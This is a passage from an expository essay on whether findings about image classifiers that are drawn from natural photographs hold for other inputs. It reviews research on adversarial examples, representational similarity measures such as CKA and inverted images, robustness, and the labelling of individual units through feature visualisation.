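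This seems to conflict with Sabour and colleagues' finding that their altered images were close to the guide in the seventh layer, but they searched for images that were close in that layer, while Zhang and colleagues searched only for a particular output. A network can assign an image to a class without representing it like a typical member of that class. Sabour and colleagues also measured how close each altered image was to its guide, while Zhang and colleagues compared patterns of differences among 40 images, which can match even if the individual images aren't close to their counterparts.

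### Do adversarial examples reveal what the network uses on photographs?

One reply to all these results is that nobody will meet such inputs by chance. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) uses this reply to explain how researchers can largely reconstruct an image from its early-layer representation even though tiny changes to an image can disrupt representations. The paper points out that this disruption requires adversarial noise, which is very unlikely to occur in natural images. The calculation for random noise supports this. If adversarial examples were only accidents of one network's weights, we would also learn little from them about how that network classifies ordinary photographs.

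Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool a network trained on different images. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on each half. Adversarial examples made for a network from the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network from the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes by a little over half, to a standard deviation of 0.1, raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so their shared weakness must come from something else, such as the architecture or regularities that both halves contain.

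In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data. They distinguish robust features, which still predict the class after small changes to the image, from non-robust features, which predict the class in photographs but whose connection with it can be reversed by a small change. On this view, an adversarial change adds a faint pattern that occurs more often in photographs of the class the network wrongly predicts. People don't notice the pattern, but it helps predict the class, so training a network only for accuracy encourages its use.

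To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that a network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. A dog with a faint adversarial pattern for "cat" became a training example of a cat. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the patterns were meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. When the new labels were chosen at random, it got about 63% right. In a harder version, all images of a class were given the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible dogs would call dogs something else. The new network still got about 44% right.

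This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes contain information that networks can use on real photographs, but not that all of them do. In a published response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that look like accidents of a particular network, because they don't carry over to other networks and a new network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs from them.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most adversarial examples, the features these inputs expose also affect how the network classifies every photograph. The rarity of adversarial inputs is then a much weaker defence of findings made on natural images. A finding that a network is 95% accurate on photographs still stands, but a finding that it recognises cats by their ears and whiskers may be wrong even for photographs. Ears and whiskers occur together with faint patterns that a researcher can't see,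 and a sample of unaltered photographs doesn't show which of these the network uses.

The main method for reducing this reliance is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial changes during training and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. It has made networks more robust, but they are still less accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The best networks get nearly all unaltered photographs right. They predicted from the trend with larger networks and more data that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated a similar limit for people, because some of the attacked images no longer look like their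 original class. *SPOOF* showed that unrecognisable images also remained a problem in 2025.

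## Do two networks that look alike on natural images stay alike on other inputs?

Working out how one network recognises dogs takes a lot of effort, and the result is more useful if it also applies to other networks. It will apply if networks that start from different random weights learn the same features from the same photographs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gave this possibility its name and looked for it in four networks. A stronger claim, the universality hypothesis, is that all networks trained for a given task are highly similar. Researchers have mostly tested both claims on photographs, but some have also compared networks on other inputs.

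### Matching the units of separately trained networks

The four networks had almost the same architecture as AlexNet and learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Each labelled just under 59% of the validation photographs correctly. A unit's position within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units together with their weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Li, Yosinski and colleagues therefore paired each unit with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across the ImageNet validation set.

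In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. The matches were closest on average in that layer and poorest in the fourth. Some matches got much worse when each unit had to have its own partner, possibly because one network uses six units for something, such as faces, that another covers with five. Li, Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also has features the others lack.

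Even in the first layer, such a match may not carry over to other inputs. Suppose that patches of photographs vary in two independent ways, smooth shading s and fine detail d, and that shading has 250 times the variance of detail, which is about the ratio between the average strong and average weak directions in CIFAR-10. Before the ReLU, one unit computes s + d and the other computes s − d. If d has a variance of 1, each unit has a variance of 251 and their covariance is 250 − 1 = 249, so their correlation on photographs is 0.99. On static, s and d have the same variance, so the two units are uncorrelated. Two units can match almost perfectly on photographs even though their weights are at right angles. Comparing the weights directly would reveal this in the first layer, but there is no such simple check for deeper units.

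### How linear CKA compares two layers

Later studies mostly compare whole layers instead of single units. The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To calculate it, researchers feed the same n images through both networks and put the activations of the chosen layers into two tables, X and Y. Each table has a row for each image and a column for each unit. They subtract each column's mean and compute

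CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, apart from a constant factor. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

An equivalent way to calculate the score is to compare each network's representations of every pair of images, by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products. For each network, this gives an n × n table of how alike its representations of the images are. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Reordering or rotating a layer's units doesn't change its table, so it doesn't change the score.

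The 2019 paper found that CKA could match corresponding layers of convolutional networks trained from different random initial weights, whereas several older measures could not. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) collects many such results. For example, networks trained with and without class labels have very similar intermediate layers but different final layers.

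*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) uses an imaginary pair of units to show what such scores can miss. A unit in one network detects cat ears, and a unit in the other detects cat tails. On four photographs, two of cats and two of cars, both units have activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which become ½, ½, −½ and −½ after subtracting the mean. YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY all equal 4 × ¼ = 1, so the score is 1.

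If we replace the photographs with images of a whole cat, a cat without a tail, a toucan with a cat's tail, and a car, the ear unit gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and the tail unit gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The products of the centred activations are ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, which add up to zero, so the same two networks now get a score of 0.

CKA can also be high when two networks have quite different features, if those features vary little on the chosen images. Suppose each layer has one unit that both networks share, with a standard deviation of 10 on these images, and one unit of its own, with a standard deviation of 1. If all the units are otherwise uncorrelated, CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. On inputs where the networks' own units vary as much as the shared one, it drops to 0.5.

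Small variations can also matter for accuracy. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, cite an earlier finding that CKA hardly changes when researchers delete components of a representation that strongly correlate with accuracy.

### Why random networks can look alike

Images with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Suppose a layer's weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². For two images x and y, the product (w·x)(w·y), where w is a unit's weight vector, averages σ²(x·y) over many units. A wide random layer therefore roughly preserves the similarities between the images, up to scale. Two such layers have a CKA close to 1 even though neither has been trained. A ReLU distorts the similarities, but in nearly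 the same way for both layers.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found this effect in real architectures. They made a pair of random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A second pair consisted of the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. On 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, the first layers of the random pair had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the trained pair's 0.95.

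To correct for this, they subtracted a multiple of the table of pixel similarities from each network's table, choosing the multiple that left the smallest remainder, and then computed CKA on the remainders. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, with the trained pair higher, as one would expect.

The number of images also affects the score. If two layers with D units each gave random, unrelated activations, their expected CKA on n images would be about D/(D + n). For 512 units, that is 0.34 with 1,000 images but 0.96 with 20. This effect may have contributed to the 0.99, although it is weaker when activations vary mainly in a few directions.

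In a larger test, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, compared each with the ImageNet network, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. They produced the random networks in two ways, with noise and by shuffling the weights. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, using ordinary CKA, none of the 50 pairs scored clearly higher than the noise-based pairs, and 28% scored clearly higher than the shuffled ones. Using the corrected score, all 50 did in both comparisons, but from the fifth block on, at most 4% did. Networks trained on such different datasets may have little in common in their deeper layers, or the corrected score may be too crude to detect what they share.

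The correction doesn't solve the problem of the ears and tails. Those two units agree because ears and tails occur in the same photographs, not because the photographs have similar pixels. Testing for this kind of agreement requires images that contain one feature without the other.

### How to make an inverted image

Such images are hard to find among photographs, but a search can construct them. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022), by Jones and three colleagues, compares networks on inverted images, which give one network nearly the same representation as a chosen photograph. The procedure has four steps:

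1. Pick a target photograph, such as a cat, and a seed photograph from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Feed the target through the first network and record its representation in the last layer before the class scores.
3. Change the seed's pixels by gradient descent to reduce ‖φ(seed) − φ(target)‖ / ‖φ(target)‖, where φ is the representation in that layer. Jones's code takes 2,000 steps by default and sets practically no limit on the distance from the seed.
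4. Feed the resulting inverted images through the second network and compare the two networks' representations.

The search usually has many solutions. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, while the last layer before the class scores in ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. At a typical image, a very small change in any of at least 148,480 independent directions therefore leaves the representation almost unaffected.

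Starting from a seed matters because gradient descent leaves unchanged whatever doesn't affect the network's representation. In Jones's example, optimizing against the tail network gives the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, because ears wouldn't bring the representation any closer to the cat's. The second network's ear unit therefore stays inactive, and the similarity that came from photographs of whole cats disappears.

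### Similarity scores on inverted images

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between them was 0.67 on validation photographs, and much lower on images inverted through one network of each pair. But the more robust adversarial training had made a network, the more similar it was to other networks, including those with different architectures. Jones and colleagues proposed a modified universality hypothesis, that networks converge on similar features if training makes them robust enough.

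Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently developed almost the same method in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation the same. Starting from static, they inverted 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs through a reference network. They used CKA to compare a second network's representations of the original photographs with those of the inverted images. A high score means the second network also treats the originals and the inverted images as alike.

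The table gives their results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks with different random starting weights. Where a cell has two figures, each uses a different network of the pair as the reference. In the last row, the first figure uses the standard network as the reference and the second uses the robust network.

| Pair of networks | CKA on photographs | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case | Same label on inverted images |
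|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.085, 0.064 | 52%, 35% |
| Both robust | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.096, 0.078 | 89%, 90% |
| One standard, one robust | 0.536 | 0.405, 0.509 | 0.054, 0.070 | 14%, 56% |

The two standard networks look slightly more alike than the two robust ones on photographs, but the robust pair is far more alike on inverted images. A researcher with only photographs would therefore have wrongly concluded that the standard networks are more alike in which changes they ignore.

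Nanda and colleagues argue that no similarity score based only on photographs could have revealed this. An invariance concerns what happens when someone changes the input, and passive observation can't determine the effect of an intervention. Shared invariance can also depend on which network is the reference. A network that gives every image the same representation ignores every change that an ordinary network ignores, but the ordinary network doesn't ignore every change that this one does. CKA gives a single number for both directions, so it can't show this difference.

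To test the worst case, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the reference network represents like the originals but that the second network represents as differently as possible. The scores fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the robust one. So two networks can be alike on photographs and on ordinary inverted images but still disagree on inputs chosen to separate them. Nanda and colleagues consider this measure too pessimistic for comparing networks, because all of them get nearly the same low score. But the low scores do show that in no pair do both networks ignore the same changes throughout the input space.

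The similarity of robust networks also depends on how they were made robust, so resistance to small changes is not enough to make two networks alike. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with three methods that gave similar accuracy, both on ordinary photographs and under adversarial attack. Shared invariance was mostly around 0.5 between networks trained with different methods, compared with 0.93 between two networks trained with the same method.

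### What a low score on inverted images proves

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows examples of inverted images from standard networks that look almost identical to the seed. The search matched the target's representation through changes that people hardly notice, much as Sabour and colleagues made one photograph's representation resemble another's in CaffeNet's seventh layer. Inverted images from robust networks, however, contain visible parts of the target. When the target was a fish, for instance, the search added fins and scaly texture to the seed but left out the dark background.

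An inverted image may not contain exactly the features a network uses, because gradient descent tends to make the pixel changes that alter the representation most for their size. If a network uses ears, tails and a faint pattern that is common in cat photographs, the search may add only the pattern, because that requires the smallest change. A second network that doesn't respond to this pattern will get a low similarity score, even if both networks use ears and tails on photographs.

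A low score therefore refutes the claim that two networks represent all inputs alike, but it doesn't prove that they use different visible features on photographs. However, in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, faint patterns that networks learned from relabelled images helped them classify ordinary photographs. If the patterns in inverted images are of this kind, two networks that respond to different patterns also process ordinary photographs differently.

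The same reasoning may explain why robust networks are more alike on inverted images. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so the search has to add something larger than a faint pattern to match the target. Larger features, such as fins, are more likely to affect other networks too.

### Robust networks on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues tested the modified universality hypothesis with more measures and more data. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, four on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset) and seven on CIFAR-10. They trained versions of each network at several robustness levels ε, where ε is the maximum length of the adversarial changes made during training, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The levels were 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, plus 3 for ImageNet and ImageNet100, which have larger images than CIFAR-10. For an ImageNet picture, a change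 of length 3 amounts to about two grey levels per value. They compared only networks with the same ε and the same training data.

They compared predictions as well as representations. Agreement is the share of images to which two networks give the same label. A second measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the full lists of class probabilities. For representations, they used CKA and three alternatives:

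- Procrustes similarity rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.
- Jaccard similarity finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in each network and measures how far the two sets overlap.
- Representation topology divergence compares how the images group together in the two networks.

As robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed less on regular ImageNet photographs but more on inverted images. Whether robust training makes networks behave more alike therefore depends on which kind of image they are tested on.

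The fall on photographs should be interpreted with care because robust networks are also less accurate, and accuracy limits how much two networks can agree. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 labelled 75.8% and 73.7% of the photographs correctly. They must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 75.8 + 73.7 − 100 = 49.5% of the photographs. They must disagree on at least 2.1%, the difference between their accuracies, so their agreement lies between 49.5% and 97.9%. With adversarial training at ε = 3, their accuracies were 62.8% and 56.8%, and the possible range was 19.6% to 94.0%.

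A fall from 75% to 65%, for example, would move these two networks from 53% to 61% of the way up their possible range. Klabunde and colleagues report that agreement rises when they measure it this way, but note that the bottom of the range is unrealistic, because the networks would have to make errors on different images as far as possible and never choose the same wrong label. The observed agreement was also well below the upper limit, so lower accuracy didn't force it down. The results are evidence against the idea that robust networks make nearly identical predictions, but weaker evidence that robustness itself makes networks disagree.

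The representations showed a different trend from the predictions. On ImageNet photographs, all four similarity measures rose with robustness, so the earlier result wasn't specific to CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10 photographs, only Jaccard similarity had a statistically significant correlation with robustness. On inverted images, representational similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets.

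The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect weak networks. Without adversarial training, several of the larger ones reached only 81% to 83% accuracy, whereas Nanda and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 reached 95%. The ImageNet100 result is more convincing because its standard networks classified 79% to 83% of images correctly, with 100 possible classes.

Klabunde and colleagues report changing each ImageNet seed in three steps to make their inverted images, while Jones's code uses 2,000. If these are the same kind of step, Klabunde and colleagues' images may match the targets' representations less closely than Jones's.

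To explain how representations can become more alike while predictions agree less, Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the representations differed mainly on photographs that the networks labelled differently. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four measures showed higher similarity on those photographs than on the ones where the labels agreed. The fourth, Jaccard similarity, was lower, but by less than one shared neighbour out of ten.

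They then replaced the final layer of each network, which turns the representation into class scores, and trained only the new layer. Although less accurate, the networks with new final layers agreed more than the originals, except in one group of pairs that included a poorly performing ResNet-18. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the final layer. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers settle late in training and leave the final layer too little time to converge. Their result also shows that similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour, even on the photographs used to compare them.

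### What people see in inverted images

Vision scientists call two different stimuli metamers if they look the same to an observer. In 2019, Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to networks by making model metamers, which are the same thing as inverted images. They started from random inputs and adjusted them to match the representation of a photograph at different layers of networks trained on ImageNet. A person insensitive to the same changes as the network would see the photograph's content in the result. People's perception matched the early layers somewhat better than the late ones, where it shared none of the networks' invariances. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found much closer agreement with human perception in robust networks, including their late layers.

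Feather and colleagues also tested metamers on other networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). According to Klabunde and colleagues, networks of the same architecture could recognise each other's metamers from early layers, and adversarial training improved this recognition.

These tests avoid a weakness of comparing people and networks on photographs. A network can label as many photographs correctly as a person while ignoring very different aspects of them from those a person ignores, because those aspects rarely vary independently in photographs. They do in metamers, but searching for metamers may favour the network's most unusual invariances, just as searching for inverted images may favour faint patterns.

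### Early and late layers on altered pictures

Inverted images are optimised, so the results on them don't show how networks compare on off-distribution inputs that nobody has optimised. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared ImageNet networks on 17 off-distribution variants of ImageNet. They found the mapping that best fits one network's representations to the other's, then measured the correlation after applying it.

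In early layers, two networks were almost as closely aligned on the altered pictures as on ordinary ones. In later layers, they diverged more as the shift grew. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to early layers detecting edges and corners, which occur in nearly all pictures, while later layers respond to features more specific to the training task.

Cianfarani and colleagues found a similar difference between layers with adversarial inputs. They compared how a standard network represents photographs and adversarial versions of them. CKA stayed high in the early layers, up to a third of the network on two subsets of ImageNet, but fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In robust networks, it stayed high throughout. This experiment compares a network with itself, but it suggests that findings about photographs also extend most safely to slightly altered ones in the early layers.

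However, alignment in early layers can be nearly automatic. Suppose two networks have first layers with 64 channels that each cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Each patch contains only 27 numbers, and 64 random weighted sums are almost certainly enough to recover all of them. Before the ReLU, each channel in one network is then an exact linear function of the other network's channels, for both photographs and static. This holds even if neither network is trained. Kapoor and colleagues' main comparison is stricter because it allows only rotations and reflections, but similarities between the input images can raise its score too.

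Kapoor and colleagues also measured alignment during training and found that most of it appeared in the first pass through ImageNet, well before the networks became accurate. They infer that it comes largely from the architecture and the statistics of the images rather than from the networks' final solutions to the task. Comparing the trained networks' alignment scores with those of untrained networks on the same altered images would show how much of the early alignment is learned.

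This inference bears on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks are converging on a common representation across kinds of data such as images and text, especially as they grow larger and learn more tasks. One proposed reason is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. If alignment between ImageNet networks mostly appears before they can do their task well, this reason can't explain most of that alignment. But Kapoor and colleagues tested image networks trained on ImageNet, so their result doesn't rule out the proposed mechanism for larger networks trained on many tasks. The divergence of later layers on altered pictures counts more directly against the expectation that a common representation holds for any input. The hypothesis could still be right for the kinds of data that the networks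 learned from.

Other results suggest that comparing networks on photographs gives some information about how they handle altered pictures. Cui and colleagues report that their corrected similarity scores, measured on familiar data, correlate better with accuracy on off-distribution data than ordinary similarity scores do. Kapoor and colleagues found that alignment in deeper layers correlated with accuracy on the altered pictures, while alignment in early and middle layers did not. A correlation across many networks helps to predict which ones will stay accurate after a shift, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular pair will represent the new images alike.

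All 17 datasets still consist of pictures of objects from 16 broad categories drawn from ImageNet. They are much closer to what users might submit than static is, but they cover very little of the input space. On static, whether two networks look alike could depend on what researchers compare. If outputs drift towards the training data's class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs, two networks trained on the same data might assign nearly the same probabilities to static. Linear CKA would not detect this agreement, because it subtracts each unit's mean and is unaffected by the overall size of the activations. It would compare only the small variations in each network's responses from one static image to another.

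## Does a unit's meaning on natural images hold for other inputs?

Many findings about image networks are labels for single units, such as "dog-face unit" or "curve detector". A good label lets people predict the unit's activation on images they haven't tried. How well those predictions hold for inputs other than photographs depends partly on how researchers arrived at the label.

### How a unit gets its label

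The most common method is to name the unit after what the few photographs that activate it most strongly have in common. These photographs give little evidence about weaker activations, and they can't show which of several features that occur together the unit responds to. If they all show clocks, the unit might respond to clocks, to numerals or to round outlines.

Researchers can test properties separately by drawing simple synthetic images and varying one property, such as the radius of a curve, while keeping everything else the same. This method only tests properties that researchers thought to draw.

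Feature visualisation uses a search instead. Starting from random noise, a program changes the pixels by gradient ascent to maximise

a(x) − λ × R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for unwanted properties such as fine-grained noise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without such restrictions, the search tends to end in adversarial patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. Programs therefore often shift and rotate the image slightly during the search as well, which favours patterns that still work after small movements. If numerals don't excite the unit, the search has no reason to draw them, so the result can show which part of a clock matters. But it shows only what excites the unit most, and its appearance depends on the penalty as well as on the network.

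### A curve detector tested on several kinds of input

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used all three methods on ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They claimed that each unit responds to curves of a particular orientation, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture. Much of their detailed work was on one unit, 3b:379.

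Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the program rewarded different kinds of image. The unit could still have responded weakly to something else, so the researchers sampled ImageNet images at every level of activation. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Straight lines mostly left the unit near its threshold. The most negative totals before the ReLU came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

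Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the strong activations were on curves, but the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, because a further visualisation showed subtle curves in many of the other images. But that visualisation method searches for whatever excites the units in the layer below, so it could exaggerate the curves, and a second person's labels would have been better evidence.

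Drawn curves excited the unit by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and filling made little difference, and angles excited the unit more as they were rounded into curves. The label thus predicted the unit's response even to plain drawings, which are off-distribution for a network trained on photographs. However, some barely perceptible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature altered the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues varied only these two properties, and they expect worse cases among all possible pixel changes. The label is therefore accurate for drawn curves in general but can fail for particular ones.

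*Curve Circuits* (2021) adds evidence from the weights. The researchers worked out how the network computes curves and built artificial curve units by hand on the same principles. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial units' activations were close to the learned units'. This supports the claim about mechanism better than any set of photographs could, though the comparison covers only drawn curves, not, for instance, adversarial images.

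The researchers first estimated that the work on the ten units would take a week, but it took months. They argue that a quick look at a visualisation and some photographs is usually enough to find a unit's main function, as it was for the curve detectors. Drawings alone can mislead, as they do for 4a:406, a unit in the next layer. On drawn curves, it looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

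### Artificial stimuli or natural scenes?

The use of drawn curves comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long studied visual neurons with simple patterns such as bars and gratings. In 2005, two articles in the same journal disagreed about this approach. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued that natural stimuli were vital. Most ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimuli, and they doubted that experiments with such stimuli alone could explain how the visual system handles the scenes an animal encounters. A neuron's response to a scene isn't a simple sum of its responses to the parts, so its responses to individual bars may not predict its response to a forest.

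Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended simple stimuli in *In praise of artifice*. They agreed that a theory of vision has to predict responses to any stimulus, including natural scenes, but they considered natural images a poor tool for finding that theory. Many properties of a natural image vary together and outside the experimenter's control, so it is hard to tell which one caused a response. They argued that researchers should build models from responses to artificial stimuli and then test the models on natural images.

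InceptionV1 has an example for each side. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, and researchers needed drawings to isolate the curve. For 4a:406, the drawings were misleading and the photographs revealed the cups. But the two sides disagreed mainly about the order of work, since both wanted to predict responses to natural scenes. Answering the measure-zero objection takes more than either side did, because a description that works for gratings and forests may still fail on adversarial images. Someone studying an artificial network can at least test it on all of these with little effort, whereas an experiment on an animal leaves time for only a limited number of images.

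### How well people can predict a unit's activation

A label may feel convincing without helping anyone predict what the unit does. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested directly how well people could make such predictions. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either photographs or feature visualisations. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered nine networks and 767 units.

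With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. Feature visualisations helped less for every network tested. They worked better for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one of the same architecture, but photographs were still far more helpful.

In these trials, the two new photographs had the most extreme activations in ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme pairs. Accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning that it still activated the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does. With visualisations as references, accuracy fell close to chance.

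The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so Zimmermann and colleagues expected the unit to behave similarly on less extreme photographs. That makes it less likely that the drop occurred because the unit responded to dog faces at the top of its range and to something else lower down. The participants had learned what the unit's extremes looked like, but not a rule that covered the rest. Many labels therefore have problems even on ordinary photographs, before anyone tries an unusual input.

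### Visualisations and photographs inside the network

A visualisation that people find convincing may still activate a unit for different reasons than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit corresponds to a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

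They measured the similarity of two images in a layer by the rank correlation of their activations, which is high if the same units are relatively active for both. They then scaled it as

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average for photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if a class's visualisations are as similar to its photographs as those photographs are to one another, and 0 if they are only as similar as photographs of other classes are. For example, the score would be 0.1 if s_same were 0.30, s_diff 0.20 and s_vis 0.21.

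The scores were roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a cat photograph were about as similar to those for the cat visualisation as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The scores rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations there could have arisen in different ways. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

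This conclusion is a little stronger than the scores support. In the earliest layers, two cat photographs may have little more in common than a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza, so a low score means less there. A score of 0 shows only that the visualisation lacks what distinguishes photographs of its class, not that it activates units in a way no photograph does. The result is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, where researchers have described units that respond to parts of objects. A useful visualisation of a cat should activate more of the cat-related units than a picture of a pizza does. The experiment tested one visualisation method on class units, so it doesn't directly show that visualisations of curve detectors are misleading. Photographs and drawings agreed with the visualisation for those detectors.

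The mismatch also counts against relying on photographs. The image that the search produces strongly activates the cat unit, but through most of the network it lacks the activations that cat photographs share. A detailed account of how middle-layer units combine to produce the answer "cat", based only on photographs, could be right for photographs and still fail to explain why the visualisation gets the same answer. The experiment is a reason to distrust visualisations if researchers want to explain how the network recognises cats in photographs, but a reason to distrust photographs if they want to know everything that activates the cat unit.

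Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What the strongest and weakest images can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative. They treat a unit as a function f that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation method supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. The question is whether a person could use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

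Without further knowledge, we can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations and be wrong by at most half the range. By the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any network, there is a second network with the same highest and lowest images on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input. This holds even if we know that the network was trained to minimise its error on data, or that it is built from linear pieces. No rule can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

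A function of two pixels is enough to show the problem. Let each pixel value run from 0 to 1, and compare

f(x1, x2) = 0.9 × x1 + 0.1 × x2
g(x1, x2) = 0.1 × x1 + 0.9 × x2

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. We can tell from the image that maximises the activation that brightening either pixel raises it, but not which pixel matters more.

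Of the types of function they list, Geirhos and colleagues can guarantee accurate predictions only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input. The easier question also has a reliable answer if the activation is known to change slowly enough between similar images. A deep unit with thousands of inputs fits none of these cases.

The theorem is about worst cases, and photographs would be no better by the same standard. If a unit could be any function, its activations on a million photographs would also establish nothing certain about its activation on the next image. A trained network isn't an arbitrary function, and researchers can inspect its weights. In the two-pixel example, inspecting them would answer the question immediately. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from visualisation alone, but it doesn't show that typical visualisations are misleading. Geirhos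 and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods.

### One neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

The choice of natural data can matter as much as the choice between natural and artificial images. The clearest demonstration comes from text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 activations in its final layer. They looked up which sentences activated one of these neurons, number 221, most strongly in several datasets:

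| Source of sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

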